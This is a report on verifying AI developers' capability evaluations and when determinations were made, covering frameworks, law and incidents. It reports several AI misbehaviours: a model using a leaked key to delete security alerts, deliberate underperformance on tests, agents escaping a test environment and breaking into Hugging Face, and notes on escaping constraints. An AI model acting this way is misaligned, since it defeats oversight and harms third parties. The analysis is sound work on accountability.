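# Verifying AI developers' own evaluation records, and when a capability determination was made

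## What a capability determination is and what records lie behind it

A capability determination is an AI developer's formal judgement that one of its models has, has not, or may have reached a defined level of dangerous capability. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make these determinations. They test their models because nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do once trained. They look for abilities that could cause great damage, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without a person directing the attack.

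The consequences of a determination depend on the company's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities it tests for, what level of each is too high, and what safeguards it must then have. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research itself). Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical, which are written descriptions of a capability level. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as the kind that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as the kind that could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical,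 OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and it has committed to halt further development until it has specified what they are.

The thresholds describe real-world effects a model could have. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. No test measures this directly, so a developer can only measure how the model performs in simulated networks and on practice puzzles, and then someone has to decide what the results mean.

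### From a saved model to a signed judgement

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes its cybersecurity tests fairly fully. A system card is the public report on a model's tests and safeguards.

As a model changes during training, the developer saves copies, called checkpoints, and someone has to choose which one to test. OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to release and to some systems that only its own staff will use. Where it expects serious danger before release, it commits to selecting "an appropriate checkpoint during development", and the company decides what is appropriate. The record of this step consists of the checkpoint's identity, the date staff saved it and the reason for choosing it. The company normally keeps this record in its own systems.

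One product name can cover several sets of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and outsiders see only the name. OpenAI aims to test a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, which may mean building a separate variant. GPT-5.3-Codex had two outside testers: the security firm Irregular, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Both worked on what OpenAI describes as a "near-final, representative version". That version may well have been close enough to the released model, but readers of the model's card have only OpenAI's word that it was representative.

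The testers then decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's abilities. The same model can fail a task in a plain conversation and complete it when given a command line, more time and a few restarts. OpenAI says it aims to approximate what a capable attacker could draw out of the model, and it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

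OpenAI used three sets of tests for GPT-5.3-Codex, each with its own rules. The first set was capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string. The model had a Linux machine with common attack tools and made 16 attempts at each challenge. OpenAI reported "pass@12", roughly the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in 12 tries. The second was CVE-Bench, a public collection of real flaws in web applications, for which OpenAI reported the single-try success rate over three runs. It ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because it had trouble moving the test to its own infrastructure. The third was the Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated break-ins on an emulated network, where OpenAI counted one success in 16 trials as a pass.

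These rules strongly affect the score. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 0.1, that gives 10% for a single try, about 72% for 12 tries and about 81% for 16, so changing one setting can make the same model look weak or strong. A usable evaluation record therefore has to include the version of the test, the tools, the number of tries and the budget for each try, along with the transcripts, which are the full logs of what the model wrote and did. The developer keeps these records and publishes only a score and a few sentences of description.

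Software can check whether the model retrieved the flag, but somebody has to read the transcripts to see how. One Cyber Range scenario required the model to learn a network's detection rules and evade them. GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alerts and was locked out. It then found a key that the test's builders had accidentally exposed in a log, used it to get into the alerting system, deleted the alerts and retrieved the flag. Under the one-in-16 rule, that attempt would have counted as a pass. OpenAI fixed the leak and reran the scenario, the model failed, and the published table lists the result as "FAIL". In another scenario the model also found a shortcut through exposed logs, but it kept its pass because it solved the task in the intended way after the repair.

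OpenAI disclosed both episodes and seems to have handled them reasonably. But the final score depends on a repair, a rerun and a decision about which run to count, and outsiders know of these only because the company chose to mention them. Scores also depend on how OpenAI counts refusals. On one biology test, GPT-5.3-Codex declined to answer, or answered only in part, 8.3% of the time. When OpenAI judges internally whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts such responses as successes so that it doesn't mistake caution for inability. Its published chart evidently doesn't count them that way, because OpenAI attributes an apparent dip in an older model's score to refusals. The score the committee sees can therefore differ from the published one even if nobody has misreported anything.

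### Why no single score settles it

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are test scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach them on all three cybersecurity tests, which are a set of puzzles, CVE-Bench and the Cyber Range. It did no better on the puzzles than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had rated below High. On CVE-Bench it scored 90%, compared with 87% for its predecessor. The large gain was in the Cyber Range, where it passed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor passed eight.

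OpenAI said it rated the predecessor lower because that model lacked operational consistency, and CVE-Bench is the test it pairs with consistency. OpenAI does not claim that this test alone decided the rating. If it had, the threshold would have been between 87% and 90%. With three runs at each of 34 challenges, that gap is about three runs out of 102, which would be an odd basis for a judgement about large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI describes excelling on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. It notes that the puzzles have scripted solutions, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the Cyber Range has no defenders to notice an intruder and respond.

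The outside evidence was mixed. Irregular allowed the model up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted it when it gave up. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of Irregular's simulated network attacks, but an older model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, had solved 100% with different supporting software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of a harder set of multi-stage scenarios. Apollo reported that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, and that in some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A low score from such a model is weak evidence of low ability. In such cases, OpenAI undertakes either to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

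Staff compile the automated results, with any observations that affect their interpretation, into an internal Capabilities Report. It goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's safety leaders, which may conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study by human experts. Under the framework, the decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

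OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports that reach the group, and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary, within limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, also describes keeping a written justification for accepting any remaining risk, including the conditions under which that justification might no longer hold.

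OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before public release. A single model may now have several reviews on record, where it once had one before launch.

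### What reaches people outside

Most outsiders see only the system card. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked area and its reasons for releasing the model, but reserves the right to redact or summarise. The safeguards chapter of the GPT-5.3-Codex card is a public summary of a longer internal report. A recent card such as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on the evaluations behind each threshold, and a change log, because companies edit cards after they publish them. OpenAI (2026) amended the card for its GPT-6 Astra model on 22 September, to note that it had updated some of the alignment tests and to add the new results, and again on 29 September.

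A few outside evaluators see more. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups what they receive into access to the model, information about it (including the developer's own test results), and time, and reports that evaluators often get too little of each. For example, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without the developer's results, an evaluator with access to the model can run new tests but cannot check the developer's earlier ones.

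In November 2026 OpenAI went further and agreed to admit four research organisations, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive checkpoints, evaluation data and technical documentation, depending on what each assessment needs. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages would be an obvious place to look for evidence of when staff first took a worrying result seriously.

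### "Has reached", "has not reached" and "cannot rule out"

A developer needs a positive demonstration to announce that a model "has reached" a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company judged Astra to have met the Critical cybersecurity threshold after experts watched it find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks. Some weeks earlier, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had said only "cannot rule out".

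The reliability of a finding that a model has not reached a capability threshold depends on how hard the testers looked for that capability. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the GPT-6.2 card, quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol, released with it, does not. To check the finding on Sol, an outsider would want to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the capability.

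The remaining verdict is that the developer cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's test results led it to this verdict on GPT-5.3-Codex, so it treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI's governance framework explains that failing some tests can help to show that a model is below a threshold, but passing them does not show that it is above. In principle, a "cannot rule out" verdict triggers the same safeguards as a "has reached" verdict, although Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) mentions an earlier dispute over whether OpenAI applied all of them to GPT-5.3-Codex.

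### Integrity, completeness and timing

An evaluation record consists of the model version, the test version, the settings, the transcripts, the scores, the analysis and the sign-off. An outsider who wants to rely on it has to establish three separate things.

A record has integrity if its transcripts and scores are the ones the test produced, with no later edits. It is complete if nothing is missing, including abandoned runs, runs from before a repair and tests on other checkpoints. Timing is when each step happened. A determination has many dates, including the days when staff saved the checkpoint, the test finished, someone read the transcripts, the committee decided and the card came out. A company could give almost any of these as the day it knew. Integrity, completeness and timing don't show whether the judgement was wise, because people can interpret even a perfect record poorly.

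A record can pass on integrity and timing but fail on completeness, as an invented case shows. Suppose a developer's framework requires experts to look more closely at any model that scores above 60% on a hacking test. Staff run the test on one checkpoint on 3, 4 and 5 March and get 52%, 71% and 55%. In June a reviewer asks for the record, and the company provides only the runs of 3 and 5 March. Both files are exactly as the test software wrote them, and both dates are correct, so the record passes on integrity and timing. It fails on completeness because it omits the 4 March run, and the reviewer, seeing nothing above 55%, agrees that the model has not reached the threshold. Staff may have had a decent reason to discard that run, such as a password exposed in a log, as in OpenAI's simulated network. The reviewer would have to read the 4 March transcript to judge that reason, but nothing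 in the two files suggests that the transcript exists.

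## What depends on the date, and which records the law makes developers keep

In the invented case, the company that left out its 4 March run may have broken no law. That depends on whether any law required it to keep the run, show it to anyone, or act by a certain day once staff had seen the score. Three sets of rules come closest to requiring these things. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) repeats much of the Californian text and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has its AI Act (2024) and a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter sets out how developers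 of the most capable models can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code.

### Duties and deadlines

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which companies used to do voluntarily, and to comply with it. Each company still sets the thresholds in its own framework. If it breaks its own rules, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or up to 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

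California law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, and a system card can serve as one. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as an autonomous cyberattack. The report must state the model's release date, but it need not give the date of any test or of the decision about what the tests meant.

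Some models are never released to the public, or are used by the company's own staff for months first. For such models, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services has to agree to any schedule other than every three months.

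Both states also require reports of a "critical safety incident", which they define narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI about the break-in, and their letter mentions no death or injury. Even this incident would therefore probably start a reporting deadline only if it fitted the fourth kind.

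The European rules apply earlier in a model's development. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, document its adversarial testing and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the code also send a report on each such model to the Commission's AI Office.

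| Rules | Duty | Deadline | What starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York | Review the safety framework | At least once a year | The calendar |
| California, New York | Publish a changed framework, with reasons | 30 days | A material change to the framework |
| California, New York | Publish a transparency report | Before or at release | Release of a new or substantially changed model |
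| California, New York | Send the state a summary of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or another schedule | The calendar |
| California | Report a critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | Report a critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
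| California, New York | Tell a suitable authority about imminent danger | 24 hours | The developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | File a statement of ownership and contacts | Before operating; renewal every two years | Developing, deploying or operating a model in the state; a change of ownership or details brings renewal forward |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk | Two weeks | The model meets the condition, or it becomes known that it will |
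| EU AI Act | Report a serious incident | Without undue delay | The incident |
| EU code | Complete a safety framework | Four weeks | The notice to the Commission |
| EU code | Send the AI Office a model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Release |
| EU code | Report a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |

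No deadline in the table runs from a capability determination. Most follow an incident, a release or a compute threshold, and the others follow the calendar or a change in the company's own documents and details. New York's act uses "determination" to mean a finding that an incident has happened. The European code comes closest to an exception, because signatories must update a model report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Learning that a model had crossed a capability threshold might well be such grounds, although the developer makes that judgement too.

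Suppose a company's safety committee decides on 1 March that a model already in internal use has reached a threshold, and the company releases the model on 1 September. SB 53 doesn't require the company to report that decision publicly until the release, six months later. State officials may learn of it sooner from a quarterly summary, which they must keep confidential. If the company recorded the decision as made on 25 August, the public report would still be due on the same date.

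The determination does have legal effects through the company's own framework. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so the date of a Critical determination helps establish when OpenAI had to start applying the safeguards its framework requires during development. A later date would shorten the period in which OpenAI could have been in breach. Allegations that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex also rest on this duty to comply.

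### Proving what a company knew

An authority that accuses a developer of reporting an incident late has to prove when the reporting period began, which depends on when the developer knew or should have known about the incident. To prove that the developer knew, the authority needs evidence that someone there was actually aware of the incident by a given day. To prove that the developer should have known, it needs evidence that a reasonably careful developer with the same information would have found out by then.

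California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident but doesn't define the word. Under its ordinary meaning, an authority would have to prove actual discovery, so the 15 days would start later for a company that is slow to read its logs. New York's deadline is 72 hours, which Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, count among the act's marked departures from California. New York's deadline also starts when a developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. An authority would have to show which facts the company had learned by a certain day and that they were enough to support that belief, but not that any committee had reached a conclusion.

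This is still not a full "should have known" rule, because the developer must have learned the facts. The act doesn't settle whether a company has learned something that is in its logs but that no one has read. It also doesn't specify whose knowledge counts, which matters because an engineer may have understood a transcript days before any manager heard about it.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how the reporting deadline depends on the date from which it is counted. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the incident was reportable, California's deadline would have been 4 August, counting from OpenAI's finding. It would have been 28 July if counted from 13 July, on the theory that OpenAI should have noticed the attack while it was happening. New York's 72 hours,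 had they applied, would have ended on 23 July counting from the finding, or 16 July counting from 13 July.

The Iowa Attorney General and colleagues argued that OpenAI was "on notice of the risks" before the attack. They cited press reports that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on escaping the company's constraints, that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous evaluations. If accurate, these reports are decent evidence that OpenAI should have expected trouble, but much weaker evidence of when it knew about this attack. Some of them also rely on unnamed sources.

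The date of a notice can be disputed even when everyone agrees that an incident took place. This happened after OpenAI delayed notifying Australia about an incident involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. An affected organisation can use its own logs to establish when an outside system connected to it, but not when the developer's staff first realised that the system was theirs. The developer normally holds that evidence.

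The California Legislature told the Office of Emergency Services to set up a reporting mechanism that covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The list omits the date of discovery, although the 15-day reporting deadline runs from that date. New York's list also omits it. Officials in either state could presumably add the discovery date to their forms, which would at least commit the developer to an answer.

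The ban on false statements raises similar problems of proof. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they also forbid large developers to make such statements about compliance with their own frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim that a model was below a threshold could still be a violation. To judge whether the claim was reasonable, an authority would need the test results that the developer had on the day it made the claim.

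### Which records a developer has to keep

Neither American law directly requires a developer to keep its test transcripts. The only retention duty in each law concerns redactions. A developer may remove information from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

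That duty covers only what a company redacts. A company that blacks out a paragraph about a hacking test has to keep the paragraph, but if its published summary never mentions the 4 March run, it has redacted nothing and the five-year rule doesn't cover the transcript. Since the laws ask for summaries of assessments, most of an evaluation record can stay out of the published document without being redacted. A company might still have to keep more if its own framework commits it to.

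New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in June 2025, in the original version of the RAISE Act. It would have required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind their assessments in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. In the amended act, the legislature repealed the article containing this rule and replaced it with text that is modelled on California's law and has no such duty. This was probably the most important change in the amendments for anyone trying to check a determination years later.

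The European rules go further. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's testing and results, and to give that documentation to the AI Office on request. Under the code, signatories keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, with the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. Their model reports must also include random samples of inputs and outputs from the relevant evaluations, so that officials can interpret the scores for themselves. These duties would make it harder to discard an inconvenient test quietly, but they don't require developers to keep every transcript, and the company compiles the descriptions itself.

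### The attorneys general's letter

In American courts, a party that can reasonably expect litigation must preserve relevant evidence, even if no statute requires it to keep those records. Lawyers therefore send preservation demands, which make it hard for the recipient to claim later that it did not expect a lawsuit. Losing or destroying evidence that should have been preserved is called spoliation.

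The letter of 3 August 2026 was such a demand. Attorneys general from 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material "relating in any way" to their subjects. Several categories cover the intrusion, the unreleased model that took part, and any internal investigation or public statement. One covers OpenAI's "discovery or awareness" of the intrusion, the evidence that would settle when the company knew. The letter also covers all current and past evaluations in which OpenAI prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation, including any use of a test called ExploitGym. The remaining material includes earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models, safety procedures for evaluations, complaints or recommendations about safeguards, and materials relating to staff who knew about any of this.

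The categories would include much of the evaluation record behind OpenAI's cybersecurity determinations: transcripts, settings, analysis, and perhaps the internal messages that outside assessors don't see. But the Iowa Attorney General and colleagues asked OpenAI only to keep these materials, not to share them. Their letter also can't restore any logs that staff deleted in June under an ordinary clean-up policy.

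They warned that failure to preserve could lead to "spoliation sanctions if litigation were to ensue". In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic records. It applies if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve information and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures to cure the harm. The judge may impose severe sanctions, such as telling a jury to presume that the lost material was unfavourable or deciding the case against the party, only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. State courts have their own rules. Intent is difficult to prove when logs expire automatically, but a company that leaves automatic deletion running after receiving such a letter has a much poorer excuse, so the date of the demand matters a good deal.

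The letter also asked OpenAI to stop the evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced exploitation until it could show that it can run them safely. The request is understandable after the July break-in, but stopping these evaluations would leave OpenAI with less evidence the next time it has to determine whether a model has crossed a cybersecurity threshold.

### Where the official inquiries stand

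Subpoenas, which legally require a company to hand over documents, followed. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced one on 24 August. California's attorney general disclosed his on 1 October, and Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes it as part of a broader investigation of cybersecurity risks from OpenAI's models. On 2 November, Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported that Delaware's Department of Justice had also served a subpoena, a year after it approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring.

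At the federal level, members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September with questions about the break-in, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the subpoenas to safety incidents, while Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, links them to consumer harms. An investigation of consumer harm could, but need not, examine when a capability determination was made. It might do so if, for instance, a company had told customers that a model was safe after its staff had concluded otherwise.

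Other cases against OpenAI are mainly about how ChatGPT treats its users. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) describes a June subpoena, which predates the break-in, on subjects such as advertising, health data and the treatment of minors. On 14 October, eight states, six of which had signed the August letter, sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and that no court has established the allegations. The cases overlap somewhat with capability testing. One demand would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas also wants a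 pause on advanced model testing and $10,000 per violation.

In early December, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the suits by what the states allege. The public steps in the other inquiries so far are letters and demands for documents. If OpenAI still has the transcripts and messages that a system card leaves out, officials could get them by subpoena, but the public might never see them.

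### When money depends on a determination

A private contract can make more money depend on a determination than either state's penalties do. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor, tied payments to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition is at least as open to argument as any safety threshold. Under the terms the companies announced in October 2025, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until an independent expert panel verified OpenAI's declaration that it had reached AGI.

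OpenAI therefore stood to save money at Microsoft's expense by declaring AGI early. A safety threshold creates the opposite incentive, since a positive finding means extra safeguards and possibly a delayed release. The same company could have had reason both to call a model AGI and to rate it below Critical.

The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration. Its role began only after OpenAI had made one, so it could not have caught a company that kept quiet about a capability it had already reached, which is the greater worry for safety thresholds. In April 2026 the two companies amended the contract so that the revenue share no longer depended on technical progress, including any finding about AGI. That is a sensible solution for two businesses dividing revenue, but a safety framework can't copy it, because the purpose of a threshold is to make safeguards depend on what the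 model can do.

### Does liability discourage record-keeping?

One objection to all these duties is that they encourage companies to write less down. Because an engineer's worried message can be subpoenaed and used as evidence, lawyers may advise staff to raise concerns by telephone, to leave preliminary conclusions out of reports, or not to run a test whose result would oblige the company to act. A deadline that runs from "discovering" an incident also rewards companies for looking less closely.

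The objection is strongest for informal records. A developer can hardly run a large evaluation without producing transcripts and scores, and it needs them to improve the model. It can manage without messages like "I think we're over the line", and losing them would make dates harder to prove.

Legislators have responded partly by making candour less risky for developers. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from public-records requests in both states. The good-faith exception also gives a company a reason to record its reasoning at the time, since a dated memo explaining why a score of 71% seemed unreliable is better evidence of good faith than a recollection two years later. New York's act creates no right for private parties to sue over violations and preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in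 *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, read the governor's changes as an attempt to soften liability for companies that report.

Another response is to require the records, as the European code does and the first version of New York's act would have done. Failing to produce a required document is then itself a violation. Spoliation rules work less well because they punish the loss of existing evidence and can do little about a conclusion that nobody wrote down.

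Whistleblower protection helps with unwritten conclusions, since an employee can report what people said in a meeting. Under SB 53, a developer may not silence or retaliate against a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law. The employee can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those the report accuses.

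The burden of proof in a retaliation case favours the employee. If an employee shows that the protected report more likely than not contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A written performance record from before the report would help the company prove this, which gives it an incentive to keep such records.

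California's protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the test servers, and who might be the first to notice a missing run, may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead. Journalists and outside researchers are not on the list of protected recipients. New York's article has no section on whistleblowers, though in August the attorneys general separately demanded that OpenAI take no adverse action against staff for protected whistleblowing. Even a well-protected employee may only be able to testify that the committee discussed the result "sometime in the spring", which is too vague to settle a dispute over a 72-hour deadline.

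## How records are altered or selectively shared

No court, regulator or outside investigator has publicly proved that a frontier developer deliberately falsified its safety evaluation records. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people outside the companies have seen such records, and because records can mislead even when every entry is true and the company has kept everything the law requires. Staff decide what to test, how hard to push the model, which results to count and what to publish. They could abuse any of these decisions, or get them wrong in good faith.

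### Choosing the checkpoint, the tools and the effort

Checkpoints of the same model can have different strengths. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, some of the checkpoints it tested did better on chemical and biological tests, and others on hacking or autonomous work. A developer that tested only one could easily pick one that was weak in the area that mattered. Anthropic considered the scores of every checkpoint it tested, and for many dangerous-capability tests it used the highest-scoring one. That is a sensible rule, but readers have to trust that Anthropic didn't leave out any checkpoint it tested.

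The tools a model is given and its effort setting can change a score just as much. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at low effort and 65.4% at maximum. More effort doesn't always help. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, the model scored 62.7% at high effort but 59.5% at maximum. Anthropic also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench and got 57.5% with one set of supporting software and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. On one AI research task, an experimental set of tools more than doubled the performance of Opus 4.6. A developer that wanted a "not reached" finding could use the plainer tools and still report the result accurately.

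These choices leave a trace in each run's configuration file, which the developer keeps. A reader of the system card can notice that a setting is missing but will rarely know that a better one was available. Once the model is released, outside researchers can rerun a public test with better tools, and a much higher score would suggest that the developer hadn't tried very hard.

In April 2025 the operators of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, complained about Meta's entry for its Llama 4 Maverick model. Willison (2025) quotes their statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had published the weights of the ordinary version, so the operators could add it to the leaderboard and compare the two. Nobody outside the company can make such a comparison when both versions are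 private.

### Choosing which runs to count

In the hypothetical case of the three March runs, the company left out the one high score. Simple arithmetic shows how much a company can gain this way.

Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% on a test of 150 tasks, and the developer treats any score of 45% or more as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The standard error, which is the typical distance between one run's score and the true rate, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 150), or about 4.1 points. A score below 45% is more than 1.2 standard errors below the true rate, which happens by chance in about 11% of runs. The chance that at least one of k independent runs scores below 45% is 1 − 0.89ᵏ.

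| Number of runs | Chance that at least one falls below 45% | Lowest score to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 21% | 47.7% |
| 5 | 44% | 45.3% |
| 10 | 69% | 43.7% |
| 20 | 90% | 42.4% |

If a company runs the test ten times, there is a more than two-in-three chance that its lowest score will support a false "not reached". If the company reported only that run, the transcript would still be genuine and the date correct.

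Reviewers need to know the total number of runs because what they can infer from a score depends on how many others there were. Suppose a company reports a score of 44%, and a reviewer wants to know whether the model's true rate is 40% or 50%. If the company ran the test once, a score below 45% is about eight times as likely at a true rate of 40% as at 50%. If it ran the test ten times and reported only the lowest score, a score below 45% is almost certain at 40% but also has a 69% chance at 50%, so the ratio falls to less than one and a half. Averaging all ten runs would avoid the problem, because at a true rate of 50% the average would fall below 45% only about once in 20,000 times.

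This can happen without anyone deleting anything. Suppose staff see a score of 51%, suspect a bug and rerun the test until they get a score below 45%, which looks normal to them. If they are willing to try ten times, they have the same 69% chance of ending with a reassuring result, even if they sincerely believe they are fixing the test.

The calculation assumes the model has a 50% chance of solving each task. Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, so scores vary less between repeated runs on the same tasks. If the model solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its true rate is still 50%, but only about 2% of runs fall below 45%. The chance that at least one of ten runs does so is about 19%, rather than 69%. Choosing the lowest run still multiplies the risk of a false "not reached" about ninefold.

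Selection can also push a score upwards. In the invented test, a model with a true rate of 40% has a 67% chance of scoring 45% or more at least once in ten runs. For GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking puzzles, OpenAI recorded the 12-try success rate "over the best set of rollouts" (attempts). If this means the best 12 of the 16 attempts at each puzzle, one success in the 16 is enough for the puzzle to count as solved. Overstating a dangerous ability, though still a mistake, is usually safer than understating it.

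A discarded run leaves traces in the logs of the system that assigns computing jobs, in usage bills and in backups, and deleting the transcript doesn't remove them. An internal auditor or an investigator with a subpoena could compare the job logs with the reported runs, although a short test may be hard to spot among thousands of other jobs. Someone who has only the system card can't find the run.

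### The Leaderboard Illusion

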